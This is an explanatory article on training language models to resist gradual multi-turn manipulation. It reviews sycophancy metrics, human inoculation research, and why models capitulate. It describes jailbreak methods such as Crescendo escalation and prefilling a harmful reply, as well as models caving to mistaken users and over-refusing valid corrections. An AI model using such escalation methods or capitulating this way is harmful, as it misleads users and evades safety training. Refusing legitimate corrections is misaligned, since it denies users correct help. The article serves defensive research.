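# Inoculation-style training of language models against gradual conversational manipulation

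## What is gradual conversational manipulation, and how is resistance to it measured?

Gradual conversational manipulation leads a language model, over several turns, to an answer or action that it would reject if a user asked for it directly. Inoculation-style training is one proposed defence. Developers train the model on weakened or practice attempts at manipulation, each paired with the response the model should give, and hope that it will then withstand stronger attempts. The analogy comes from inoculation theory, a social-psychological account of how people who have answered a weak argument come to resist a stronger one.

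In an invented example of gradual manipulation, a user asks a chat model which planet is the hottest, and it correctly answers Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat. The user objects that Mercury is closer to the Sun. The model stands by its answer, adding that Mercury reaches about 430 °C on its day side, while Venus stays at about 465 °C. In the third turn, the user mentions a schoolteacher who always said Mercury, and the model replies that it depends on what one means by "hottest". In the fourth, the user sounds hurt and asks for a plain yes, and the model agrees that Mercury is the hottest planet. The user offered no new facts after the second turn. The same model would have said no if the user had started by asking it to confirm that Mercury is the hottest.

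Manipulation in this case targets what the model asserts. It can also target what the model agrees to do. A successful attempt of this second kind, in which the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, is usually called a jailbreak. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of models under long disagreement, separates the two, because its simulated user is stubborn and mistaken but is not trying to break a developer's rules. The right response also differs. A user who disputes a fact may be correct, so a model that never changes its answer is also failing. Manipulation aimed at actions is difficult to resist because the model should grant most of the requests along the way.

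An escalation attack starts with harmless requests and moves in small steps toward a forbidden one, with each step building on what the model has already written. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, named their version Crescendo and compared it to the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Each message can look harmless on its own, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

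### How developers train a chat model

To build a chat model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. At that stage the network can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers add those behaviours in post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three main methods for this: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

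Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers supply prompts and good responses, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the training procedure scores them. The best-known variety uses human feedback. As *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people rank answers, developers fit a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and an algorithm updates the language model's weights using the reward model's scores.

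Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a prompt $q$, which may be a whole conversation so far, developers collect a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Training then widens the margin

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered one response relative to that copy. The expression follows from the definition of reward in *Value Drifts* (2025), whose remaining term depends only on the prompt and so cancels. DPO suits work on manipulation because a pair can hold the two ways a conversation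 might go. For the fourth turn about Mercury, the rejected response would be the capitulation, and the preferred one would repeat that Venus is hotter and give the reason.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that someone made in order to cause its failures, together with the desired response. It has a compact statement as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\left\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_h}\left[\max_{a\in A}\ \ell(\theta;a(x),y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]\right\}$$

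Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. $D_h$ is a collection of cases $x$ that an attacker might exploit, each paired with the desired response $y$. $A$ is the set of manipulations available to the attacker, and $a(x)$ is the case after manipulation $a$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the desired response little probability. $D_u$ is a collection of ordinary requests with good answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over a collection. In the first bracket, the attacker picks the manipulation that makes the loss largest. The developer then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small, while the second term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. The formula simplifies an objective in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). The original objective also explicitly lowers the probability of the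 harmful response.

In a conversation, $a$ is a plan for choosing each message based on the model's last reply, and nobody can search through all such plans. Developers instead use recorded attacks or train a second model to play the attacker. Inoculation-style training, taken literally, replaces $A$ with a smaller set of weakened or practice attempts. A low loss on that set doesn't guarantee a low loss on the most damaging member of $A$, so only experiments can show whether the protection carries over.

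"Inoculation" also refers to several other techniques in machine learning. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers ask for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model does not show it when the request is absent. Here, as above, inoculation-style training means practice on manipulation attempts with the right response supplied.

### Flip rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

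The flip rate is the share of answers that change after a given number of persuasive turns. It needs a direction. Misleading persuasion pushes a model from a right answer to a wrong one, and corrective persuasion pushes it from a wrong answer to the right one, which gives two rates after $n$ turns:

$$F_{\mathrm{mis}}(n)=\Pr(\text{wrong after } n \text{ turns}\mid\text{right at first})$$

$$F_{\mathrm{cor}}(n)=\Pr(\text{right after } n \text{ turns}\mid\text{wrong at first})$$

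A good model has a low $F_{\mathrm{mis}}$ and a high $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) call a high $F_{\mathrm{mis}}$ gullibility and a low $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ stubbornness. It is easy to forget that $F_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is measured only over answers that were initially correct. In their experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at first answered 55.85% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After three turns of misleading persuasion, it answered 27.32% correctly, but this is not a retention rate because it is a share of all the questions. Of the initially correct answers, 51.08% flipped.

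Sometimes a model withdraws its answer without committing to another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, count these cases separately. One of their two very small models did this in 8.2% of conversations and the other in 1.4%, although their flip rates were nearly equal at 43.1% and 41.8%. Tang and colleagues grade each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the false one). The third reply about Mercury ("it depends") would score about 2, but a plain flip rate would not count it.

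Flip rates also depend on how long the pressure lasts, so short tests can understate how easily a model gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises the older FlipFlop experiment, in which a single bare challenge flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models. Tang and colleagues had a second model argue for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. On 100 questions with a false assumption built in, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had endorsed the falsehood on 51% by turn 5 and 97% by turn 25. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 25% and 65%. These counts include six questions for Gemini and two for GPT-5.6 Terra on which the model failed to state the correct position at the start.

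Models also change their answers when the user doesn't challenge them. To account for this, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replays each conversation without the user's challenge and subtracts the changes that still occur. On long arithmetic problems, the rate of these unprompted changes reached 26% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Across ten models, susceptibility to a user who states the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to susceptibility to a user who only disputes the answer (an average rank correlation of −0.01). A model's flip rate under one kind of challenge is therefore poor evidence of its flip rate under the other, at least when the model answers freely rather than in a yes-or-no format.

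For actions, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or goals for which the model gives the forbidden response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published rates count goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, the number in one study that the paper re-examines.

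Measuring resistance also requires a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the judge flags a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is $t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The measured rates are 46% for the system where the judge misses successes more often than it wrongly flags failures, and 60% for the system where the reverse is true. Multi-turn attacks are harder to judge because a model may refuse the final request after supplying useful parts of the answer earlier. When *MT-JailBench* (2026) counted only successes on which three judges agreed, the rates fell most for attacks originally evaluated with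 permissive yes-or-no judges.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, where a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. They test for this with harmless requests that share words or topics with forbidden ones.

### Discrimination and response bias

A low flip rate under misleading persuasion can come about in two ways. The model may be able to treat manipulative and legitimate input differently, which is discrimination, or it may lean toward resisting whatever the input deserves, which is response bias. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of misleading attempts that the model resists and $FA$ (for "false alarms") the share of valid corrections that it resists. With $z$ the inverse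 of the standard normal distribution function, the standard formulas, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give them, are

$$d'=z(H)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(FA)\right]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures discrimination and is zero for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of input apart. The criterion $c$ measures response bias. Since the response in question is resisting, a negative $c$ means a lean toward resisting and a positive one a lean toward yielding. Two invented models show the difference:

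| | Resists misleading persuasion | Resists corrective persuasion | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | −0.84 |

A test with misleading persuasion alone would give both models the same score, even though Model B resists persuasion whether it is misleading or valid. Suppose some training moves Model A's criterion from 0 to −0.5 without changing its $d'$. Model A would then resist 91 out of 100 misleading attempts instead of 80, but it would also reject 37 out of 100 valid corrections instead of 20. A developer who ran only the misleading-persuasion test would report a success. The same arithmetic applies to actions, with $H$ as the share of attacks that the model refuses and $FA$ as its over-refusal rate.

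Tan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that the distinction matters outside invented examples. On knowledge questions, the model changed its answer under 51.08% of misleading persuasion and 85.32% of corrective persuasion. On safety questions, the rates were only 12.47% and 26.33%. GPT-4o therefore resisted both kinds of persuasion more on safety questions, but it was worse at telling them apart. By the formulas, $d'$ is about 1.02 on knowledge and 0.52 on safety, while $c$ goes from 0.54 to −0.89. The rates for misleading persuasion alone would show the greater resistance on safety but not the poorer discrimination. The safety estimate is rough because it rests on only about 70 questions that the model first got wrong. In addition, misleading persuasion was always applied to right answers and corrective persuasion to wrong ones, so part of $d'$ may reflect how sure the model was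 to begin with rather than an ability to recognise manipulation.

This theory of human observers assumes that the criterion can shift without a change in sensitivity, and evidence from prompting and training suggests that this can also happen in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the assumption by changing prompts in ways that should bias a model's responses. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, while sensitivity ($d'$) moved reliably in only three. In a study of when models choose to act or use a tool, Dong and colleagues trained four models on the outputs of copies whose internal activity they had altered to make action more likely. This training shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, whereas training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. A gain in resistance after training could therefore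 reflect a change in the criterion, in sensitivity, or in both.

The evidence suggests that instructions added to the prompt mostly bias models toward keeping their answers, whether right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that several other models unanimously disagreed with their answer. On a broad knowledge test, the strongest published remedy led models to keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but correct 15.3 points fewer of their wrong ones. Only asking a model to reason through the question first improved both rates, and only in subjects where it could reliably work out the answer itself. The pressure in this study came from scripted peers in a single message, which differs considerably from pressure by a user who persists over many turns.

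*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) uses a simpler index, the rate of helpful answer changes divided by the rate of harmful ones. A value of 1 means that the model follows good and bad pushes equally. The index averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. The moral figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because before any pressure they matched the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, which is about chance, and so had little basis for telling a good push from a bad one.

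## What does inoculation theory say about people, and which parts could apply to a model?

Inoculation theory began as an account of how people keep their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are justified. William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed it in the early 1960s from the idea that people mostly avoid arguments against what they already think. Some beliefs are therefore kept in something like a germ-free environment. People hold them confidently but have never had to defend them, and give them up when they meet a strong counterargument. McGuire proposed first showing a person the counterarguments in a weakened form that, in McGuire's words, "stimulates—without overcoming—his defenses".

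*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes two components of the treatment, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is the realisation that one's belief is open to attack. It can come from an explicit warning or an unexpected counterargument, and in theory it motivates people to look for reasons to keep the belief. Refutational preemption means answering particular counterarguments in advance, which gives people material to use later.

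### The experiments on truisms

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis worked with cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that their students had probably never heard anyone dispute them, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. For each truism, a student worked through a defence, later read a strong attack, and then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. The defence was either supportive, giving only reasons for the belief, or refutational, mentioning counterarguments and answering them.

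In their first experiment, published in 1961, the attack came two days after the defence. Vinson (1978) reports the results in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a thesis that reviews the series. Average belief was 12.62 without an attack and 6.64 after an attack with no defence. Students given a supportive defence averaged 7.39 after the attack, which was not significantly better than having no defence. Those given a refutational defence averaged just above 10.

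The attacks in that experiment used the same counterarguments that the refutational defence had answered, so students may only have remembered the answers. In a companion study, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether protection extended to other arguments against the same belief. The attack came a week after the defence. Without a defence, it cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different counterarguments ended at 8.70, so the defence prevented about 40% of the loss. Refuting the same counterarguments was not significantly better. Both groups also found the attack less credible than undefended students did. There was only weak evidence that they had built up arguments of their own during the week, since they wrote slightly more and slightly better ones but neither difference was reliable.

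A third experiment gave a different answer. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, put defence and attack into a single two-hour session with 168 students. These are the average beliefs when the defence came first:

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted counterarguments | Attack with new counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
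| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutational defence alone gave almost complete protection against the counterarguments it had answered and none against new ones. Adding a supportive defence brought back much of the protection against new ones. The supportive defence alone produced the strongest belief before an attack but little resistance to it, so initial confidence was a poor predictor of resistance. Defences that students read after the attack worked about as well as those they read before it.

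McGuire attributed the conflict with the one-week study to the delay. In his account, a refutational defence alarms people into looking for their own supporting arguments, but they are out of practice and need time. A week is long enough, but in a single session they need a supportive text to supply the arguments. He predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow and then fade as their motivation wore off. The explanation fits all three results, but McGuire arrived at it after seeing them.

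He also warned against applying the results to other kinds of attack, such as pressure from friends or from an authority figure in the room. His students read a single authoritative-sounding essay, whereas the simulated user in *SPINE* replied to language models' objections and kept pressing for 25 turns.

The experiments also measured resistance without testing whether people could tell a good objection from a bad one, an ability called discrimination in work on models. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should get a chest X-ray each year to detect tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for the general public, so a student who resisted objections to it because of the treatment would have held on to poor advice.

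### Replication and meta-analysis

Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using one truism about antibiotics and one about education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the group given a supportive defence and 2.22 in the group given no defence. These results broadly match the 1961 pattern.

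These falls somewhat overstate the benefit. The inoculated students had just read arguments against the truisms and started lower, at 12.91 against 13.38 for the supportive group. After the attack, the inoculated group scored 11.51 and the supportive group 10.97. About half of the one-point difference between the falls therefore reflects the different starting points. The results also varied by topic. On antibiotics, for which the researchers reused McGuire's original texts, the inoculated students did not differ significantly from those with no defence.

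The standard meta-analysis, by Banas and Rains in 2010, pooled 54 tests. Fransen and colleagues report its effect sizes as $f=0.11$ for inoculation against a supportive defence and about $f=0.21$ against no treatment. For two groups of equal size, doubling $f$ gives $d$, the difference between group averages in standard deviations, so the values of $d$ are about 0.22 and 0.42. With $d=0.42$, the average treated person is more resistant than about 66% of untreated people, which is a useful effect but far from complete protection. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments, because he did not report the necessary statistics, and only about half of its studies compared inoculation with a supportive defence.

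Banas and Rains found that refuting different counterarguments worked as well as refuting the same ones. This favours the one-week study over the single-session one and is the most encouraging human evidence that practice could carry over. They also found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat, which is a problem for McGuire's explanation of the carry-over because it depends on threat increasing resistance.

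### From arguments to manipulation techniques

Refuting false claims one by one is slow when new ones appear every day, so researchers in the 2010s began to teach people the techniques behind such claims, including emotional language, false dilemmas and scapegoating. In the online game Bad News, players spread invented misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six techniques by using them. A randomised trial, *Good News about Bad News* (2020), found an effect of $d=0.60$ on how reliable players rated misleading headlines that had not appeared in the game.

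Later evidence was less consistent. In one experiment in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), 968 players rated one set of news items before the game and another after it. Half of them rated the sets in the reverse order, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same items by people who had and had not yet played. Ratings of the false items were lower after the game in one set ($d=0.20$) and practically unchanged in the other ($d=0.03$), so the apparent benefit of such a game depends a good deal on which items the researchers choose.

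*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), a paper on teaching people to use AI, summarises the largest test, which took place on YouTube. Researchers bought advertising slots for 90-second videos about manipulation techniques and reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became about 5% better on average at identifying manipulative content.

Fransen and colleagues doubt that this is the process McGuire described. His treatment strengthens a particular belief by getting people to think about the reasons for it. Technique training teaches people to recognise manipulation, but someone may recognise a misleading message and still be persuaded by it. A language model might likewise label a message as manipulative when asked and then go along with it. Technique training is still more practical for developers, who cannot list every fact and request that a user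 might bring up, but a test of it would have to record what the model finally answers or does.

### Decay and boosters

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, inoculated participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change and later saw a misleading petition that disputed it. Compared with a control group, the effect was $d=0.74$ immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Some of this effect was ordinary teaching, since inoculated people who saw the petition right after the text estimated the consensus at 92%, up from 85% before the treatment.

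A second group read the text again on about the eighth day. On day 29 the effect in this group was 0.48, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant ($p=0.085$). The second reading clearly improved people's memory of the text but had no detectable effect on their motivation to resist misinformation. The effect of the game Bad News faded faster, from 0.78 immediately after play to a non-significant 0.24 after nine days, and a booster version produced no significant effect at 29 days. Across the experiments, the effects of text and video treatments could last a month.

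Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory of the treatment best predicts how long its effect lasts, and that motivation plays a minor role. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) tested a different game. Players got better at recognising misinformation, and their knowledge of persuasion tactics helped explain the gain, but how threatened they felt did not. Together with the meta-analysis, these results suggest that people resist mainly because they remember what they learned, and less because the treatment alarmed them.

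### Does inoculation only make people more sceptical?

Many trials of inoculation games measure whether people rate false headlines as less reliable after playing. A player who had become suspicious of everything would also rate them lower. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection methods to argue that this explains much of the published benefit, because players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used true and fake headlines from India and again found no evidence that Bad News improved discrimination.

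Reporting results for true headlines as well does not fully solve the problem. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) describes how response bias alone can look like a benefit when the false items seem believable at first and the true ones seem doubtful. This could happen if doubtful items already have such low ratings that they have little room to fall. General suspicion would then lower the ratings of false items more than those of true ones, and the gap between them would widen even though no one had learned to tell them apart.

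There are two partial replies to this objection. First, people who see mostly false headlines may become suspicious because of the test itself. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites an earlier study in which playing Bad News raised the ratings of true items when the test had equal numbers of true and false ones. Second, in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), a treatment that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action ($\delta=0.11$). Their judgements of true statements for delay, and of true and false statements for action, stayed practically the same, though general disbelief should have changed those too. But the effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. The objection looks strong against Bad News and remains open for other treatments.

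How much a sceptical bias matters depends on how common manipulation is. Extra suspicion may do more good than harm for someone whose news feed is mostly false. A chat model is probably in the opposite position, because most users who dispute an answer are not trying to mislead it. After the shift toward resisting, the invented Model A resisted 11 more of every 100 misleading attempts but also rejected 17 more of every 100 valid corrections. If it met 10,000 objections, 1% of them misleading and the rest valid, the shift would prevent 11 successful manipulations but cause it to reject about 1,700 more valid corrections.

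### What each component would be in model training

| Component | In people | In model training |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Realising that a belief is open to attack | No felt counterpart |
| Weakened dose | Counterarguments in a brief form that people can answer | Short or unskilled manipulation attempts |
| Refutation | Reasons why a counterargument fails | A desired response that includes the reasons |
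| Practice | Composing one's own defence | Responses that the model generates and the training procedure scores |
| Decay | Forgetting over days or weeks | None from time alone, though later training can undo the effect |
| Booster | Repeating the treatment | Adding practice attempts to later training |

The analogy is weakest on threat. Training adjusts a model's weights by a fixed rule and does not require the model to be motivated. It therefore lacks the mechanism McGuire used to explain protection against new arguments, in which alarmed people spend the following days finding reasons of their own. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same until someone trains it again, so any protection against unfamiliar attempts must come from what the model generalises from its training examples. The human experiments cannot show how far that generalisation goes. The lack of threat may matter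 less than McGuire would have expected, because threat explains little in the later human studies. Developers can imitate a forewarning by adding a caution to the prompt, but in Hussain and Nielbo's experiments the strongest instruction of this general kind also made models keep more of their wrong answers.

The reason for using a weakened dose also differs. People need a weak dose because a strong one might persuade them. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, developers supply the desired response, so they can train the model to resist even a very persuasive attempt. They may still prefer weak attempts because these are easier to produce. There is a better reason in reinforcement learning. A model that gives in to every strong attempt never produces a resisting response to reward, but it is more likely to resist easier attempts. Adversarial training, by contrast, uses the most damaging attempt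 it can find.

Refutation applies most directly to a model, because a desired response can give the reason as well as the answer, as in the Mercury example. A bare "no" would teach the model to resist a challenge without teaching it why the challenge is wrong. The counterpart of a supportive defence would be more training on correct facts that nobody challenges, and McGuire's results are a reason to test this both alone and together with refutations. His materials had no cases in which the objection was right and the person should have given way. A developer who copied them exactly would reward resistance every time, which encourages response bias. The developer would therefore have to add examples of valid corrections, with responses that accept them, which the theory does not provide.

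The closest equivalent to active practice for a model is writing its own response and receiving a score, rather than imitating a response from its developers. Human evidence does not clearly favour active practice. According to Fransen and colleagues, reading and writing produced the same results in the original experiment. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 65 people rehearse refutations of health misinformation with a chatbot. This produced more resistance than writing refutations alone or reading a supportive text, after adjusting for people's initial susceptibility. The comparison with writing is more informative, because the reading condition also left out refutation. The attack followed immediately, so the experiment did not test how long the advantage lasts.

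People's resistance fades over time, but a model's weights do not change in storage. A model can still lose its resistance if developers later train it for other purposes and change the same weights, and its resistance may also weaken within a single long conversation as the pressure builds. If later training caused the loss, repeating the original practice attempts could repair it, much as a second reading restored people's memory of the climate text. If nobody has retrained the model, its original training is intact, so a useful booster would need to include kinds of manipulation that the earlier training left out.

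## Why do models give way over a conversation?

A deployed model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. At each turn, the model takes everything written so far as input, assigns probabilities to possible continuations and samples a reply from them. If it defends an answer in the second turn and drops it in the fourth, either the added text has changed those probabilities or the model has happened to sample a different reply. Researchers have proposed four ways the added text could change the probabilities: the model has learned to agree with users, its safety training mainly affects the start of a reply, the earlier turns make the next step look ordinary, or the conversation moves the model out of its role as an assistant. A more sceptical view is that long conversations work mostly because they give the user more attempts.

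### A learned lean toward agreeing

Researchers call the tendency to side with the user sycophancy, and they usually attribute it to preference training. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. If that is right, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should give way less often than the chat model built from it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 open models from five families would keep their correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the user replied only that the answer didn't seem right. Base models mostly kept their answers, but the released chat models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

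Chat models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user suggested it after they had answered. They followed the suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. The sentence carries the same information in both places, so these models seem to respond to the disagreement itself.

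Yao and colleagues measure firmness by a model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. A suggestion reduces the lead, and the answer can flip only if the lead falls to zero. Post-training made leads roughly two to twenty times larger, with little gain in accuracy on most question sets. As a result, when the suggestion came before the question, chat models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion reduced their leads at least as much. A larger lead protects wrong answers as well as right ones, so this looks more like response bias than better discrimination. In conversation, however, a large lead often gave no protection. The post-trained OLMo 2 models gave up all of their firmest answers when the user named an alternative, whereas Qwen2.5's chat model gave up only about a quarter.

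Preference training may not be the main cause, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at different stages of training, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning alone, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao and colleagues found that preference training reduced yielding in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in OLMo 2.

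Human preferences could still influence fine-tuning indirectly, because developers often generate the examples with models that have already been through preference training. Such influence can be hard to spot. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced sycophancy in multi-turn conversations to preference data that contained no overt sycophancy and in which only 4% of examples had more than one turn.

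The two studies of training stages reached different results for base models. In Yang and colleagues' study, base models abandoned right answers at rates of 59–78%, compared with 51–61% for the same models after fine-tuning. Differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues' simulated user offered reasons and citations, and a second model graded the free-form replies, which were often malformed when they came from base models. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer directly from the model's probabilities. Base models may therefore give way to an argument but not to mere disagreement. Yao and colleagues' test isolates social pressure better, but it covers only two turns and mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

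### Safety training that mainly affects the opening words

A tendency to agree does not easily explain why models give way on actions, since chat models usually refuse a forbidden request when a user makes it directly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that this refusal depends on the first few tokens, or short pieces of text, in a model's reply. They compared the probabilities that chat models and their base versions gave to each token of the same harmful replies. These differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

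Starting a reply with a refusal can make even a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers began its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, chat models went from almost never continuing it to continuing it more than half the time as the supplied part grew longer.

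Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training leaves this gap. People writing refusals for supervised fine-tuning naturally refuse from the first word, rather than beginning to comply and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that comes from the mathematics of prediction. If a model gives the desired token a probability $p$, and $z$ is the score from which the model computes that probability, then

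$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

The training signal therefore shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so the later tokens add little training signal. The proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but the measured values in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, so the signal from later tokens should be weaker but still substantial.

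In an escalation attack, the last request looks like a natural follow-up, so the model is likely to begin its reply helpfully. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also makes this link. After a helpful opening, little in the model's training would stop it from continuing. But Qi and colleagues tested older models on single requests, so their experiments do not show how much this weakness contributes to models giving way in real conversations.

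Models with shallow training can still distinguish harmful from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal separating the two persists deep into a reply and even strengthens, though it shows up clearly only at certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Models seem to have the relevant information but not to use it while they are writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings come from selected models and do not establish that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

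### A history that makes the next step look ordinary

Some of the best evidence on escalation attacks comes from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that developers had hardened with circuit breakers. This form of fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, so that the output breaks down. In earlier tests by the method's developers, various single-turn attacks that were not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated escalation attacks on the hardened model, and 54.2% succeeded.

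The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different attacks and different judges, and each escalation could use up to ten turns and ten retries. A fairer comparison is with the original Llama model. The same escalation attacks succeeded against it 64.2% of the time, and circuit breakers lowered that rate by only ten percentage points.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied the models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained small classifiers on these numbers to tell harmful from harmless single-turn replies, with over 99% accuracy on new examples. They then took five successful escalations and kept the final harmful reply fixed while changing how much of the earlier conversation the model received. The more turns they included, the fewer tokens of that reply the classifiers labelled harmful. The drop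 was usually sharpest when they restored just the turn before the last. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the classifiers labelled far more of the reply harmful.

The conversation history changes how the model represents its reply, but who wrote that history seems to matter little. The researchers pasted the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message and got almost identical results. This counts against the idea that a model feels bound by its own earlier words, as a person might after agreeing to a small request. The researchers also hid the earlier replies from the model. The final reply then looked more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others, so the user's messages sometimes account for most of the effect.

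Five conversations with one kind of attack are weak evidence for a general explanation. The classifiers were also trained only on single-turn text, so they may have detected some other difference between short and long conversations. Even so, the result is consistent with the weak effect of circuit breakers, which were also trained to recognize harm from single-turn examples.

Accumulated text also changes the positions models take on contested questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. Models also changed positions when nobody was trying to persuade them. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on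 political questions after reading long texts about politics. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so a change of position is not necessarily a mistake.

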